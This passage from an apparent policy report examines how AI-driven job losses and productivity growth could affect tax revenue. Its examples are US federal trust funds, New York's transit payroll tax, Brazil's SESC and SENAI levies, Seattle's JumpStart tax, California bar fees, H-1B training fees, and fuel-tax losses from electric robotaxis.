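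Other estimates of the gain are smaller. According to Reason (2026), an American libertarian magazine, one more percentage point of productivity growth a year would add $834 billion to revenue in 2036, about a fifth of the deficit projected for that year under current policies. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) uses Penn Wharton's much lower productivity estimates and finds that AI would reduce federal debt by only about $435 billion by 2035. It also reports an earlier Yale estimate, from May 2026, based on a survey of AI experts and economists. Yale found that AI could reduce the deficit by 1.63 percent of GDP in 2035, but only by 0.78 percent after allowing for job losses and spending on displaced workers.

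| Estimate | Year | Gain before offsetting effects | Gain after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, July 2026 | 2030 | About $430 billion more revenue | $216 billion |
| Yale, May 2026 | 2035 | Deficit lower by 1.63% of GDP | 0.78% of GDP |
| Harris and colleagues | 2036 | Deficit lower by about 4% of GDP | Less than 2% of GDP |
| Dynan and colleagues, fourth scenario | 2056 | Debt lower by 94% of GDP | 49% of GDP |

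About half the gain is lost in all four estimates, though for different reasons. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all apply much the same tax system to the growth they assume. Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than anything else in their model. RAND's results are probably worse because its scenarios focus on replacing workers rather than faster growth.

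### Is the worry overstated?

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, a May 2026 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, includes a simple model of how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped. The model starts with a labour share of 57 percent, its level in 2023, and total tax revenue of $4.7 trillion. It assumes that GDP grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024 and that labour income is taxed at 17 percent.

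With a steady labour share, revenue rises to about $4.9 trillion the next year. Revenue would fall below its starting point only if the labour share dropped to about 52 percent within that year. To keep revenue there, the share would have to fall to 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent in the tenth. ITIF finds this barely plausible, because the share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet spread.

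ITIF's model sets a low bar. Its GDP growth includes inflation, so it only tests whether the government would collect fewer dollars than it does now, even though the cost of pensions and hospital care keeps rising. If revenue has to keep pace with GDP, any fall in the labour share matters, and each percentage point costs the government about $50 billion a year at ITIF's tax rate. That figure is an overestimate because ITIF doesn't count any tax on the income that moves to capital.

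Payroll tax revenue would also fall well before total revenue did. At the same growth rate, labour income would be lower in dollars after ten years than at the start if the labour share fell to about 37 percent. ITIF's 21 percent figure applies to total revenue, which also includes taxes unrelated to wages.

So far, the evidence mostly supports ITIF on the labour market. The labour share has not collapsed, and the Trustees' figure for 2025 is near the bottom of ITIF's historical range but still within it, although the two measures may not be identical. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy research group, sees no evidence of massive disruption and thinks there is only a weak case for blaming AI for the slowdown in entry-level office hiring. Edwards took a similar view in August 2026.

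According to Knowledge at Wharton, employment fell by 0.75 percent between 2021 and 2024 in occupations that AI could replace completely. These occupations account for only about 1 percent of all jobs, so even a much steeper fall would barely affect payroll tax revenue. Employment growth also slowed in occupations where AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the tasks. These figures end in 2024, so they don't include any effects of more capable systems since then. Layoffs that companies blame on AI are hard to interpret, because a company can have several reasons for cutting jobs and may hire elsewhere.

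ITIF's other main argument is that displaced workers will move into new jobs, as they have before. The history that Dynan and colleagues review is more reassuring about the tax base than about the workers. When telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many of the operators were in lower-paid occupations a decade later or had stopped working. Employment generally recovered in places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs. The government can collect payroll tax from those new workers, so its revenue can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not.

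Growth could also make up for a much larger fall in the labour share than any in ITIF's data. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labour share drops by a quarter, to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of a job. But Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that GDP is about 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so total labour income hardly changes. In the modest scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment.

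### When total revenue rises and the trust funds lose money

Replacing one worker can raise total federal revenue while reducing the money that goes to the trust funds. In the table below, a firm replaces an unmarried employee with software and keeps everything it spent on that employee, including its half of the payroll tax, as extra profit. The calculation uses 2026 tax rates and the 28 percent rate that Dynan and colleagues estimate for unusually high profits.

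| Federal tax per year | Clerk earning $60,000 | Lawyer earning $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on the salary | $5,000 | $103,100 |
| Payroll tax on the salary | $9,200 | $36,300 |
| Tax on the same money as profit | $18,100 | $116,800 |
| Change in total revenue | +$3,900 | −$22,600 |
| Change in general revenue | +$13,100 | +$13,700 |
| Change in the Social Security and hospital funds | −$9,200 | −$36,300 |

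The government collects more in total after the firm replaces the clerk, because most of the tax on a $60,000 salary is payroll tax and the income tax is fairly small. It collects less after the firm replaces the lawyer. The trust funds lose money in both cases, because tax on profits goes to general revenue.

The government's gain in the clerk example depends on the 28 percent tax rate. It would break even at about 22 percent and lose about $4,500 at 15 percent, the average rate that Dynan and colleagues use for all new capital income. If competition forced the firm to pass its savings on to customers, there would be no extra profit to tax, as in RAND's at-cost scenarios.

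Economic growth can raise total revenue even at the lower rate. In the fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the extra capital income equals 35 percent of GDP, and a 15 percent tax on it raises about 5 percent of GDP. In that scenario, 6 percent fewer people work, and pay rises no faster than without AI. If the lost jobs had paid average wages, Social Security would collect about 6 percent less payroll tax than the CBO projects, even though the country would be more than a third richer. The side effects Harris and colleagues describe would also raise pension costs, because there would be more retired people as well as fewer workers.

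In the extreme scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues, total labour income stays about the same while income from capital grows by around 80 percent. Social Security would get nothing from this growth, and it could easily lose payroll tax revenue, because if the same total pay went to fewer people, more of it would be above the wage cap. The Treasury could have ample money to cover the difference, but Congress would have to change the law before the Treasury could use that money to pay full pensions.

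## Smaller levies on workers: transit, housing, culture and scholarships

If the federal trust funds lose payroll tax, Congress can make up the loss from other federal taxes. A transit agency or a scholarship fund has no Treasury of its own to cover a shortfall, and many such services depend on little-known levies. Five such levies, in New York, Brazil, Seattle, California and the US visa system, differ mostly in whose jobs they depend on.

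### New York's payroll tax for trains and buses

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs New York City's subway and buses and the region's commuter trains. Since 2009, employers in the city and seven nearby counties have paid a payroll tax that goes to the MTA. Legislators wanted it to be a "stable and reliable dedicated funding source" for transit, according to the law's text in the New York State Senate's *Imposition of tax and rate* (2025).

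An employer owes the tax if it pays more than $312,500 in wages across the region in a quarter. The rates below took effect in July 2025 and come from *Employers*, a guide by the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance.

| Quarterly payroll in the zone | New York City | Seven nearby counties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $375,000 | 0.055% | 0.055% |
| $375,000 to $437,500 | 0.115% | 0.115% |
| $437,500 to $2.5 million | 0.60% | 0.34% |
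| Over $2.5 million | 0.895% | 0.635% |

The tax has no cap per worker, unlike Social Security's, so a large Manhattan employer owes $10,740 a year on either twenty clerks earning $60,000 each or three lawyers earning $400,000 each. But each rate applies to the firm's whole payroll in the zone, so a firm whose payroll falls below a threshold pays a lower rate on all of it. A city firm with a quarterly payroll of $2.6 million owes $23,270 for the quarter. Cutting that payroll by 8 percent, to $2.4 million, lowers the tax by 38 percent, to $14,400.

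The MTA (2026) expects $5.06 billion from the tax in 2026, nearly as much as the $5.5 billion it expects from fares. It puts $3.62 billion towards running costs and debt, about 16.5 percent of the $21.9 billion total. The other $1.44 billion goes to its construction and equipment programme.

The MTA does not mention AI in its forecast for the tax, which is based on receipts up to May 2026 and talks with the state's budget office. It still expects the operating share of the tax to rise by only 2 percent between 2026 and 2030, while its costs rise by 14 percent. It projects a cash shortfall of $430 million in 2027 and $1.5 billion in 2030, before any fare rises or new savings.

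AI's possible effect on the tax has to be inferred from who pays it. Public schools, libraries and federal agencies are exempt, and local governments outside the city have been exempt since July 2025. Private employers therefore make up a larger share of the tax base than of the region's workforce, and they are the employers most likely to buy software instead of hiring. If taxable payroll in 2027 were 10 percent lower than forecast, the MTA's operating budget would lose about $358 million and the shortfall would nearly double. Fare revenue would probably fall as well, because fewer people would commute. The state also gives the MTA money from a surcharge on company taxes in the region. That money could rise if the saved wages became profit, which would offset a small part of the loss.

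The MTA is borrowing against the construction money and expects payments on the new bonds to grow from $24 million in 2027 to $710 million in 2030, almost half of that year's construction share. It has to pay bondholders first, so if wages fell, the lost revenue would reduce the construction it had planned to pay for directly.

New York has acted before to shore up revenue from this tax. The top rate in the city was 0.34 percent in 2009 and is now more than two and a half times that. When legislators cut the tax for some employers and exempted schools in 2012, they promised to replace the lost revenue from the state budget. The MTA expects that payment to stay at $244 million a year through 2030, so inflation is slowly reducing its value.

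### Brazil's contributions for culture and training

Payroll levies on Brazilian employers fund much of the country's theatre, sport and job training. Shops and similar businesses pay a standard 1.5 percent of payroll to SESC, which runs cultural and leisure centres for commerce workers and the public. Industrial firms pay a standard 1 percent to SENAI, which trains people for factory and technical jobs, and those with more than 500 workers pay a further 0.2 percent.

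The state collects SESC's contribution alongside social security contributions and passes it to SESC's national department. The department sends 80 percent of the money to regional branches, in proportion to what each state's employers paid (Sesc, 2026). A shop assistant who earns 3,000 reais a month brings in 45 reais a month, of which 36 go to the regional branch. If a supermarket replaces the assistant with a self-service till, most of the loss falls on SESC's theatres and sports halls in the same state.

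Employers in Brazil had claimed that an old law capped the base for these contributions at 20 minimum wages. In March 2024 the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the top court for non-constitutional cases, decided that a 1986 decree had removed the cap and that the contributions apply to the whole payroll. High salaries therefore count in full, which gives SESC and SENAI some protection if AI widens pay gaps. The court returned to the case in December 2025, but only to consider whether to reopen the question of how the decision applies to earlier cases, according to FIEC (2025), the industry federation of the state of Ceará.

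SESC and SENAI have less protection if AI removes jobs. SESC depends on workers such as cashiers and sales staff, and SENAI on factory workers. Both groups are large and made up mostly of ordinary earners, and no single employer matters much. SENAI is in the more awkward position because people who lose factory jobs to machines need its courses. Its income would fall just as demand for training rose, a problem Colombia's training agency also faced when it depended on payrolls.

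Collection is cheap. Some industrial firms used to pay SENAI and its sister body SESI directly. *Nota Orientativa S-1.3. 2024.09* (2026), published in April 2026 by the government's payroll reporting system, eSocial, explains how to include those firms' contributions in their ordinary payroll reports. This is convenient, but it also ties the money more closely to wages.

### Seattle's tax on high pay

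Seattle's payroll expense tax, usually called JumpStart, applies only to large employers. It began in 2021 and covered employees earning $150,000 or more, a threshold that rises with inflation. Daily Fly's *Amazon layoffs threaten Seattle’s payroll tax and holiday sales revenue* gives the current rates as 0.75 to 2.5 percent, for companies with at least $8.5 million in local payroll. About 62 percent of the money was to go to affordable housing, and the rest to small businesses, climate programmes and poorer neighbourhoods.

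Fewer than 500 companies pay the tax. In 2025 the ten largest taxpayers paid about $280 million, or 73 percent of the total, and the top hundred paid 93 percent, according to the Seattle Office of Economic and Revenue Forecasts' *Economic and Revenue Forecast August 2026* (2026). These figures imply a total of about $385 million, roughly 4.5 percent of Seattle's $8.5 billion budget.

The city has found this revenue very hard to predict.

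| Year | City's forecast | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $269 million | $311 million |
| 2024 | $406 million | $360 million |
| 2025 | $440 million, cut to $359 million in April 2025 | About $385 million |
| 2026 | $466 million, cut to $380 million in April 2025 | Not yet known |

The 2023 figures come from Capitol Hill Seattle (2025), a neighbourhood news site that quotes the forecast office, and the 2024 figures come from PubliCola, a local politics site. PubliCola's *Bad News for the City Budget* (2025) reports the forecasts for the next two years. The 2024 shortfall is the most informative because the tax base grew by only about 7 percent while the stock market rose by 25 percent. Receipts grew by about 14 percent that year, but the city had raised its rates by 6.5 percent.

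Technology companies pay much of their senior staff's compensation in shares, so when share prices rise, taxable pay rises too, even if the companies hire nobody. A 10 percent increase in taxable pay at the ten largest taxpayers would bring in about $28 million.

That is more than the city seems to have lost from its best-known round of layoffs. In late 2025 Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs, including 1,887 in Seattle. Daily Fly roughly estimates the lost payroll tax at $6 million to $12.1 million, or about $3,200 to $6,400 per job. That would be 1.5 to 3 percent of the $392.7 million the city then expected for 2026, well within the city's usual forecasting error.

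The forecast office estimates that Seattle lost about 18,000 jobs between March 2024 and March 2025, before the large cuts that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta announced in 2025 and 2026. In April 2026 the office lowered its payroll tax forecast by $16.9 million for 2026 and by $36.2 million for the following two years because it expected fewer jobs and lower share prices, according to the minutes of the Seattle Economic and Revenue Forecast Council (2026). By August share prices had recovered, and the office expected the recovery to offset most of the revenue lost to layoffs.

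The city also learns about layoffs late, because companies usually pay a quarter of the previous year's bill every three months and settle the difference afterwards. Receipts during 2026 therefore mostly reflect pay in 2025.

The forecast office writes that demand for technology workers is weak because companies expect AI to raise productivity and are spending on AI infrastructure instead of headcount. This is a forecaster's judgement about motives, and the office has not measured how many jobs AI removed. Between March 2020 and March 2025 Seattle lost about 24,000 jobs while the rest of its county gained 21,000, which looks more like employers moving than like automation. Taxes may be one reason for employers to move. *Seattle economic study finds strong tech assets, a risky concentration* (Bishop, 2026) describes a study for the city, which found Seattle's tax structure unique among comparable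 cities in penalising the hiring of senior, highly paid staff. However, GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, points out that downtown San Francisco, Portland and Chicago have also declined without any comparable tax.

AI investment is probably raising the tax's revenue as well as lowering it. Enthusiasm for AI lets companies hire fewer engineers, but it has also raised the value of the shares they give to the engineers who remain. If investors lost confidence in AI, Seattle would quickly lose the extra revenue from those shares and might not get the jobs back.

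Meanwhile, the city has come to depend more on the tax. Axios' *Seattle taps JumpStart tax to fill budget shortfall* (2024) reports that the council moved $287 million of it in 2025 and $223 million in 2026 from its intended uses to general spending. GeekWire later put one year's transfer at about $201 million, 47 percent of the tax's revenue. In April 2025, the city cut its two-year forecast for its most flexible revenue by $217.8 million. Payroll tax made up $167.4 million of that cut, according to the City of Seattle's *2026 Adopted Budget Summary*.

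In September 2026 Mayor Katie Wilson proposed closing a $175 million gap with spending cuts and leaving the tax's rates unchanged (Schlosser, 2026, *Facing ‘seismic shifts’ in tech sector, Seattle mayor freezes JumpStart tax rates*). By November the council was preparing to vote on a version of the budget that added tens of millions in spending and relied more heavily on the payroll tax (Focal News, 2026, *Seattle City Council Adds Millions to 2027 Budget*).

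### A few high earners or many ordinary workers

Seattle's payroll tax is unusual among the city's taxes. The social housing tax is a separate, newer levy on pay above $1 million, and the business and occupation tax falls on companies' gross receipts.

| Tax | Number of payers | Share paid by the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll expense tax | Under 500 | 73% |
| Social housing tax | About 220 | 66% |
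| Business and occupation tax | About 20,000 | 23% |
| Sales and use tax | About 73,000 | 10.8% |

If the ten largest payers of Seattle's payroll tax each cut their taxable pay by a fifth, the city would lose about 15 percent of the revenue. The same cuts by ten companies would barely change the revenue from New York's tax or SESC's contributions. Seattle also cut its 2025 forecast by 18 percent within months of adopting it, while the MTA's mid-year estimate for the operating share of its tax in 2026 was about 3 percent above its budget. One year's figures are weak evidence, but a tax base that depends on a few companies' share prices is bound to vary more.

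The two tax bases also respond to different kinds of automation. The table compares yearly revenue from a Seattle-style tax, at an illustrative rate of 1.5 percent on the pay of well-paid staff only, with revenue from a New York-style tax of 0.895 percent on all pay.

| What the employer does | Seattle-style tax | New York-style tax |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts ten clerks on $60,000 | No change | −$5,370 |
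| Cuts two engineers on $300,000 | −$9,000 | −$5,370 |
| Cuts the ten clerks and gives their pay to engineers | +$9,000 | No change |
| Cuts two engineers' pay from $300,000 to $140,000 | −$9,000 | −$2,864 |

In the last row the engineers keep their jobs and Seattle still loses everything, because their pay has dropped below the threshold.

If AI mainly replaces routine office and shop work, New York and Brazil are at greater risk, and Seattle could gain. If it replaces programmers and managers, or makes them cheaper to employ, Seattle is at greater risk. Amazon's layoffs fit the second case, since by one account 78 percent of the 14,000 jobs it cut belonged to middle and senior managers in its retail division.

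A broad tax base also has a weakness, because it can shrink too slowly for anyone to act. Seattle's council gets a new forecast three times a year, and a large cut in one is hard to ignore. But if payroll fell by half a percent each year, the MTA would lose about $25 million in the first year, which would be easy to mistake for the effect of a weak economy. After ten years it would be losing about $250 million a year.

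### What lawyers' licence fees pay for

Many professions pay for their own regulation. Lawyers, nurses and accountants buy a licence every year or two, and the fee funds the body that investigates complaints and can take the licence away. An active lawyer in California pays the State Bar $598 for 2026, the same as in 2025, according to the legal blog post *Bar fees approved* (2025). This includes contributions to legal aid, support for lawyers with addictions, and other programmes.

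The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2784*, an analysis of the fee bill, lists $400 of lawyers' 2024 fee for the basic licence and $40 for the Client Security Fund, which repays clients whose lawyers stole from them.

The State Bar of California budgeted for $118.4 million in General Fund revenue and $119.7 million in spending in 2026. It expected to end the year with $27.3 million in reserves, enough for a little under three months of spending. Its separate Admissions Fund, which pays for the bar exam and depends on applicants' fees, had a budget of $31.9 million in revenue and $33.6 million in spending. The Bar expected that fund to end the year with $1.7 million in reserves, enough for about eighteen days.

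Lawyers on low incomes can get a discount, but otherwise the fee is the same whatever an active lawyer earns. A pay cut that would reduce revenue for the Medicare hospital fund therefore usually costs the State Bar nothing, and AI reduces its income mainly when someone stops practising or never starts. AI's effect on the number of lawyers has to be inferred, but if 10 percent of active lawyers left, and if licence fees supplied nearly all of the General Fund, the State Bar would lose almost $12 million a year and could cover the gap from reserves for a little over two years. Replacing the lost income would require a fee of about $664. The State Bar can't decide that alone, because the legislature sets the annual fee, and the fee has only just gone up by $88, a rise that the State Bar of California's *2025 State Bar Adopted Budget* calls "historic".

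The Admissions Fund would lose revenue first. If law firms hired fewer beginners because software did the beginners' work, fewer people would take the exam, and the fund has almost no savings. Without the higher charges adopted in late 2025, it would have been further from balance.

Costs would not necessarily fall with the number of lawyers, because a lawyer who uses AI to take on twice as many cases may draw twice as many complaints while still paying one fee. Clients who get advice directly from an AI system are not covered, because the system pays no fee and the Client Security Fund covers only thefts by lawyers. Contributions to legal aid would shrink with the profession, but cheap AI advice might also meet some of the need that legal aid now serves.

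### Visa fees for scholarships and job training

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign specialists, most of them in computing jobs. Employers pay several fees with each petition. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at $2,225 to $7,595, and at $3,595 for most petitions from employers with more than 25 full-time staff. One of these fees funds training for Americans in the same kind of work, and it is $1,500 for larger employers and $750 for smaller ones. Federal law divides the revenue from this fee in fixed shares.

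| Share | Who receives it | Purpose | Implied amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Department of Labor | Job training | $188 million |
| 30% | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Scholarships for low-income science and engineering students | $113 million |
| 10% | NSF | Science and maths in schools | $38 million |
| 5% | Department of Homeland Security | Processing petitions | $19 million |
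| 5% | Department of Labor | Processing employers' applications | $19 million |

The amounts in the last column are calculated from the $18.8 million that Homeland Security expected for its account, according to OpenOMB's *H-1B Nonimmigrant Petitioner Account*. If that is 5 percent of the total, the whole fee raises about $376 million. The 30 percent share for scholarships would then be $113 million, which is close to the $112.85 million in the budget request for fiscal year 2026 in the NSF's *Summary Tables*, down from $144.41 million.

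Visa fees pay for the entire scholarship programme, which has protected it from cuts to ordinary appropriations. The same request proposed cutting the fellowships and scholarships that depend on those appropriations by 65 percent, from $472.5 million to $167.2 million, while the programme funded by visa fees was to shrink by 22 percent. However, the programme's funding depends on employers' demand for foreign staff, so a fall in that demand would reduce it.

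Congress limits new H-1B visas for most employers to 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with American advanced degrees. Employers entered well over 300,000 registrations in the lottery for fiscal year 2026. Even if AI halved the demand for foreign programmers, employers would still fill every place, and fee income from new capped visas would not change.

The queue for new visas protects only about a third of the money. Even if all 85,000 petitions carried the $1,500 fee, they would raise $127.5 million of the $376 million. Most of the rest comes from petitions for workers who already have the visa, because an employer pays the fee again for a worker's first extension and whenever it hires an H-1B worker from another company. These petitions have no cap and therefore no queue, and their number depends on how many H-1B workers have jobs and how often they change them. Layoffs could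 even raise fee income for a while, since a worker who loses a job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, and the new employer pays the fee. A long decline in computing jobs would reduce that income.

The government may remove the cushion by itself. In 2025, a presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 payment on some H-1B petitions, and the immigration agency later proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 on every petition under the cap. According to the Federal Register outline, the fee would recover the costs of the immigration, border, court, consular and labour agencies. IFP notes that it rests on a different part of the law from the training fee. None of the money would go to the scholarships. With 85,000 petitions, the new fee would raise $8.8 billion, more than twenty times the total revenue from the training fee.

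At that price employers may not want 85,000 new workers. If they filed only 50,000 petitions, the training fee would bring in up to $52.5 million less, and the scholarships would lose up to $15.8 million of that. With fewer petitions than places, each further foreign programming job lost to AI would reduce the programme's income, because nobody would be waiting to take the place.

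## Fuel taxes and the roads they pay for

AI can reduce fuel tax revenue only by changing how far cars travel or what they run on, because the tax doesn't depend on anyone having a job. So far AI has had very little effect on either. The US federal fuel tax already raises far less than the cost of the roads and public transport it supports, mostly for reasons that predate driverless cars.

### How the Highway Trust Fund works

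Congress created the Highway Trust Fund in 1956. The federal fuel tax is 18.4 cents on a gallon of petrol and 24.4 cents on a gallon of diesel, and all but a tenth of a cent goes into the fund. The fund's transit account, which helps pay for buses and trains, gets 2.86 cents of the tax on each gallon, and its highway account gets the rest. Most of the money goes to state and local governments as grants. Fuel taxes make up about 85 percent of what highway users pay into the fund, according to *Funding and Financing Highways and Public Transportation* (Kirk and Mallett, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report. Taxes on lorries and their tyres make up most of the remainder.

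For about fifty years the system roughly paid for itself. People drove more every year, and Congress raised the tax in 1959, 1982, 1990 and 1993, but it has not raised the rate since. The tax is a fixed number of cents per gallon, so revenue doesn't rise with prices and grows only if people buy more fuel.

The fund has spent more than its taxes brought in every year since 2008, and Congress has covered the difference with about $275 billion, nearly all of it from general revenue. Of that, $118 billion came from the 2021 infrastructure law. All but 4.3 cents per gallon of the fuel tax will expire at the end of September 2028 unless Congress extends it, which official projections assume it will.

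### When the money runs out

The next table combines the two accounts, using figures from CBO's *Highway Trust Fund Accounts* (2026), which the agency published in June.

| Fiscal year | Taxes received | Spending | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $47.2 billion | $79.2 billion | $31.9 billion |
| 2028 | $48.6 billion | $84.6 billion | $36.0 billion |
| 2031 | $50.0 billion | $85.0 billion | $35.0 billion |
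| 2036 | $52.5 billion | $92.1 billion | $39.5 billion |

Reserves cover the gap for now. The transit account will run out of money first, in late summer 2027, according to *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031* (2026) by the Eno Center for Transportation, a transport policy think tank in Washington. The highway account will run out in fiscal year 2028, probably around July.

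After that, like Social Security's retirement fund, it could spend only what it receives. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) estimates in *House Highway Bill Costs At Least $100-$235 Billion Over a Decade* that highway spending would fall by 40 percent. Transit would lose a larger share. On the CBO's figures for 2029, income would cover about 63 percent of planned spending in the highway account and about 40 percent in the transit account, even with the $1.2 billion a year transferred from the highway account.

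The House of Representatives has a bill to renew these programmes for five years, the BUILD America 250 Act. To keep the fund solvent until September 2031 under that bill, Congress would have to find about $150 billion more. Eno builds up the figure as follows:

1. Existing programmes would leave the fund $131.2 billion short.
2. The bill would add $16.4 billion of spending.
3. New fees on electric and plug-in hybrid cars would bring in $3.8 billion, if the money went to the fund.
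4. The two accounts need about $5 billion between them as a cash cushion.

The total is $148.9 billion. The new fees would cover less than a quarter of the bill's extra spending and none of the existing shortfall.

### Where the House bill stands

The House transport committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' one-pager on the bill (2026). State motor vehicle departments would collect an annual fee of $130 for each electric car and $35 for each plug-in hybrid. The fees would rise by $5 every two years from 2029 until they reached $150 and $50, according to CRFB's *Proposed EV Fee Could Raise $30 Billion*.

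The committee could not put the proceeds into the Highway Trust Fund, because only the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee can do that, and it had not acted on the bill. The American Public Transportation Association's fact sheet *Electric and Hybrid Vehicle Registration Fee* (2026) notes that the bill contains only a nonbinding clause on where the money should go.

By late June the bill had stalled, partly over how to pay for it, and the Senate had not formally considered a bill of its own, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026). Congress instead extended the existing programmes to 11 December 2026, but without the extra general revenue that the 2021 law had guaranteed for five years. This cut federal money for public transport by 20 percent, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization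 Extension* (2026). *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* (Wood, 2026) puts the loss across all transport programmes at $36.8 billion a year, about as much as the trust fund's yearly gap.

The full House never debated the bill. Transportation for America, which wants to scrap it, thinks a vote before the new Congress is unlikely. But Rick Larsen, who is expected to chair the committee from January, wants to use the bill as a starting point in 2027, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. At the end of November, senators expected another stopgap until February or March, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The federal fee on electric cars therefore remains a proposal. Even a one-year extension at 2026 spending levels would need about $4 billion more for the transit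 account.

### Why the fund is short

The largest cause is inflation. Consumer prices have more than doubled since 1993, so the tax on a gallon buys less than half of what it did then. If Congress had doubled the rates since then, to about 37 cents for petrol, the fund would collect about $40 billion more a year at today's fuel sales, which is more than enough to close the gap. The true gain would be somewhat smaller, because some people would drive less or buy more efficient cars if fuel cost more.

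Ditch (2026), in *CBO*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, blames spending instead. Ditch argues that Congress broke the principle that users pay by using the fund for much more than interstate highways. Public transport gets roughly a fifth of the money. The argument has some merit, since the 2021 law raised spending sharply. But returning to the earlier spending path would still leave a gap of around $10 billion a year. By CRFB's figures, the fund's programmes were on course before the law to cost about $59 billion a year over 2027 to 2031, compared with expected receipts of about $49 billion. That $59 billion would also pay for less road work than it used to.

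Fuel economy matters less, but its effect grows over time. A car's tax per mile is the tax rate per gallon divided by its miles per gallon. The driver of a petrol car that gets 22 miles per gallon pays 0.83 cents a mile to the fund, and the driver of one that gets 44 pays half as much. If average fuel economy rose 10 percent and people drove no more than before, the fund would lose about $3.6 billion a year.

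Drivers of electric cars pay no federal fuel tax, but the effect on the fund is still small. The CBO expects receipts to rise by about 1 percent a year in dollar terms through 2036. The proposed fee allows a rough estimate of the loss. It would raise about $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2031, which at around $135 a car implies 12 to 13 million electric cars. If each one replaced an average petrol car, whose driver pays about $85 a year in federal tax according to the electric-car group Plug In America, the fund would lose roughly $1 billion a year.

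| Cause | Approximate yearly loss to the fund |
|---|---|
| Fuel tax rates not doubled since 1993 | $40 billion |
| Each 10% improvement in average fuel economy | $3.6 billion |
| All electric cars expected by 2031 | $1 billion |
| One million electric robotaxis (hypothetical) | $0.4 billion |

### What robotaxis add

Only the last row of the table depends on AI, and it is based on a calculation about Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator. Awad Abdelhalim, a transport researcher at MIT, points out in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* that all the major American robotaxi companies run fully electric fleets. Waymo had 1,429 vehicles in California in August 2025, and its commercial service there covered more than 66.7 million miles that year, or about 46,700 miles per vehicle. An average California driver covers roughly a quarter of that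 distance.

Abdelhalim compares this with the same driving in petrol SUVs that do about 22 miles to the gallon, and finds that they would have paid over $2.7 million in federal and state fuel taxes. The arithmetic is easy to repeat:

1. 66.7 million miles ÷ 22 miles per gallon = about 3.03 million gallons.
2. $2.7 million ÷ 3.03 million gallons = about 89 cents of tax per gallon, or 4 cents a mile.
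3. The Highway Trust Fund's share is 18.3 cents of that, so it lost about $555,000. California lost the other $2.1 million or so.

The fund's loss was about a thousandth of one percent of its receipts. California's loss was slightly smaller than calculated, because the state charges electric cars a yearly fee of $175 (ARTBA, *39 States Have an Electric Vehicle Registration Fee*, 2025), or about $250,000 for 1,429 cars.

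The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of a 22-mile-per-gallon SUV. The lost tax falls to about $1.2 million if Waymo's passengers would otherwise have ridden in 50-mile-per-gallon hybrids, and to zero if they would have taken an electric car with a human driver. Waymo's cars also had a passenger on board only 54 percent of the time, and a household that drove itself would not have covered those empty miles or paid tax on them. But an empty car wears the road and adds to traffic as much as a full one, so the public cost of the driving doesn't fall with the lost tax.

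Scaling up the calculation is simple if every robotaxi drives as far as Waymo's do and replaces the same sort of SUV.

| Electric robotaxis | Miles per year | Lost to the Highway Trust Fund | Lost in all, at California's tax rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,429 | 66.7 million | $0.6 million | $2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 467 million | $3.9 million | $19 million |
| 100,000 | 4.7 billion | $39 million | $189 million |
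| 1,000,000 | 46.7 billion | $388 million | $1.9 billion |

A million robotaxis would cost the fund about 0.8 percent of its present receipts. States with high fuel taxes stand to lose more than the federal government. The last column overstates the loss for states that tax fuel less than California. Even if electric robotaxis replaced every petrol and diesel vehicle in the country, the fund would lose about $40 billion a year in fuel tax, slightly more than the gap it already faces.

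AI would cause only part of this loss, because some of the petrol trips would have moved to electric cars anyway. If robotaxis also made travel cheap enough that people took more trips, the extra miles would wear the roads without bringing in any fuel tax.

### A yearly fee or a charge per mile

Most states have chosen the easiest replacement, a flat yearly fee on electric cars. The American Road and Transportation Builders Association counted 39 states with one in March 2025. Hawaii charged $50, Iowa $130 and Indiana $230. The fee is cheap to collect because owners already register their cars every year. Its weakness is that owners pay the same amount however far they drive.

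| Electric car | Miles per year | Federal tax if it were a 22 mpg petrol car | Proposed federal fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light use | 5,000 | $42 | $130 |
| Average California use | 11,700 | $97 | $130 |
| Waymo robotaxi | 46,700 | $388 | $130 |

The fee would overcharge anyone who drives less than about 15,600 miles a year and undercharge everyone who drives more. The charge on a robotaxi would be a third of the charge on the petrol SUV. The bill exempts commercial motor vehicles, but the federal definition it uses mainly covers heavy vehicles and those carrying more than eight people for pay, so an ordinary five-seat robotaxi would probably still be charged the $130.

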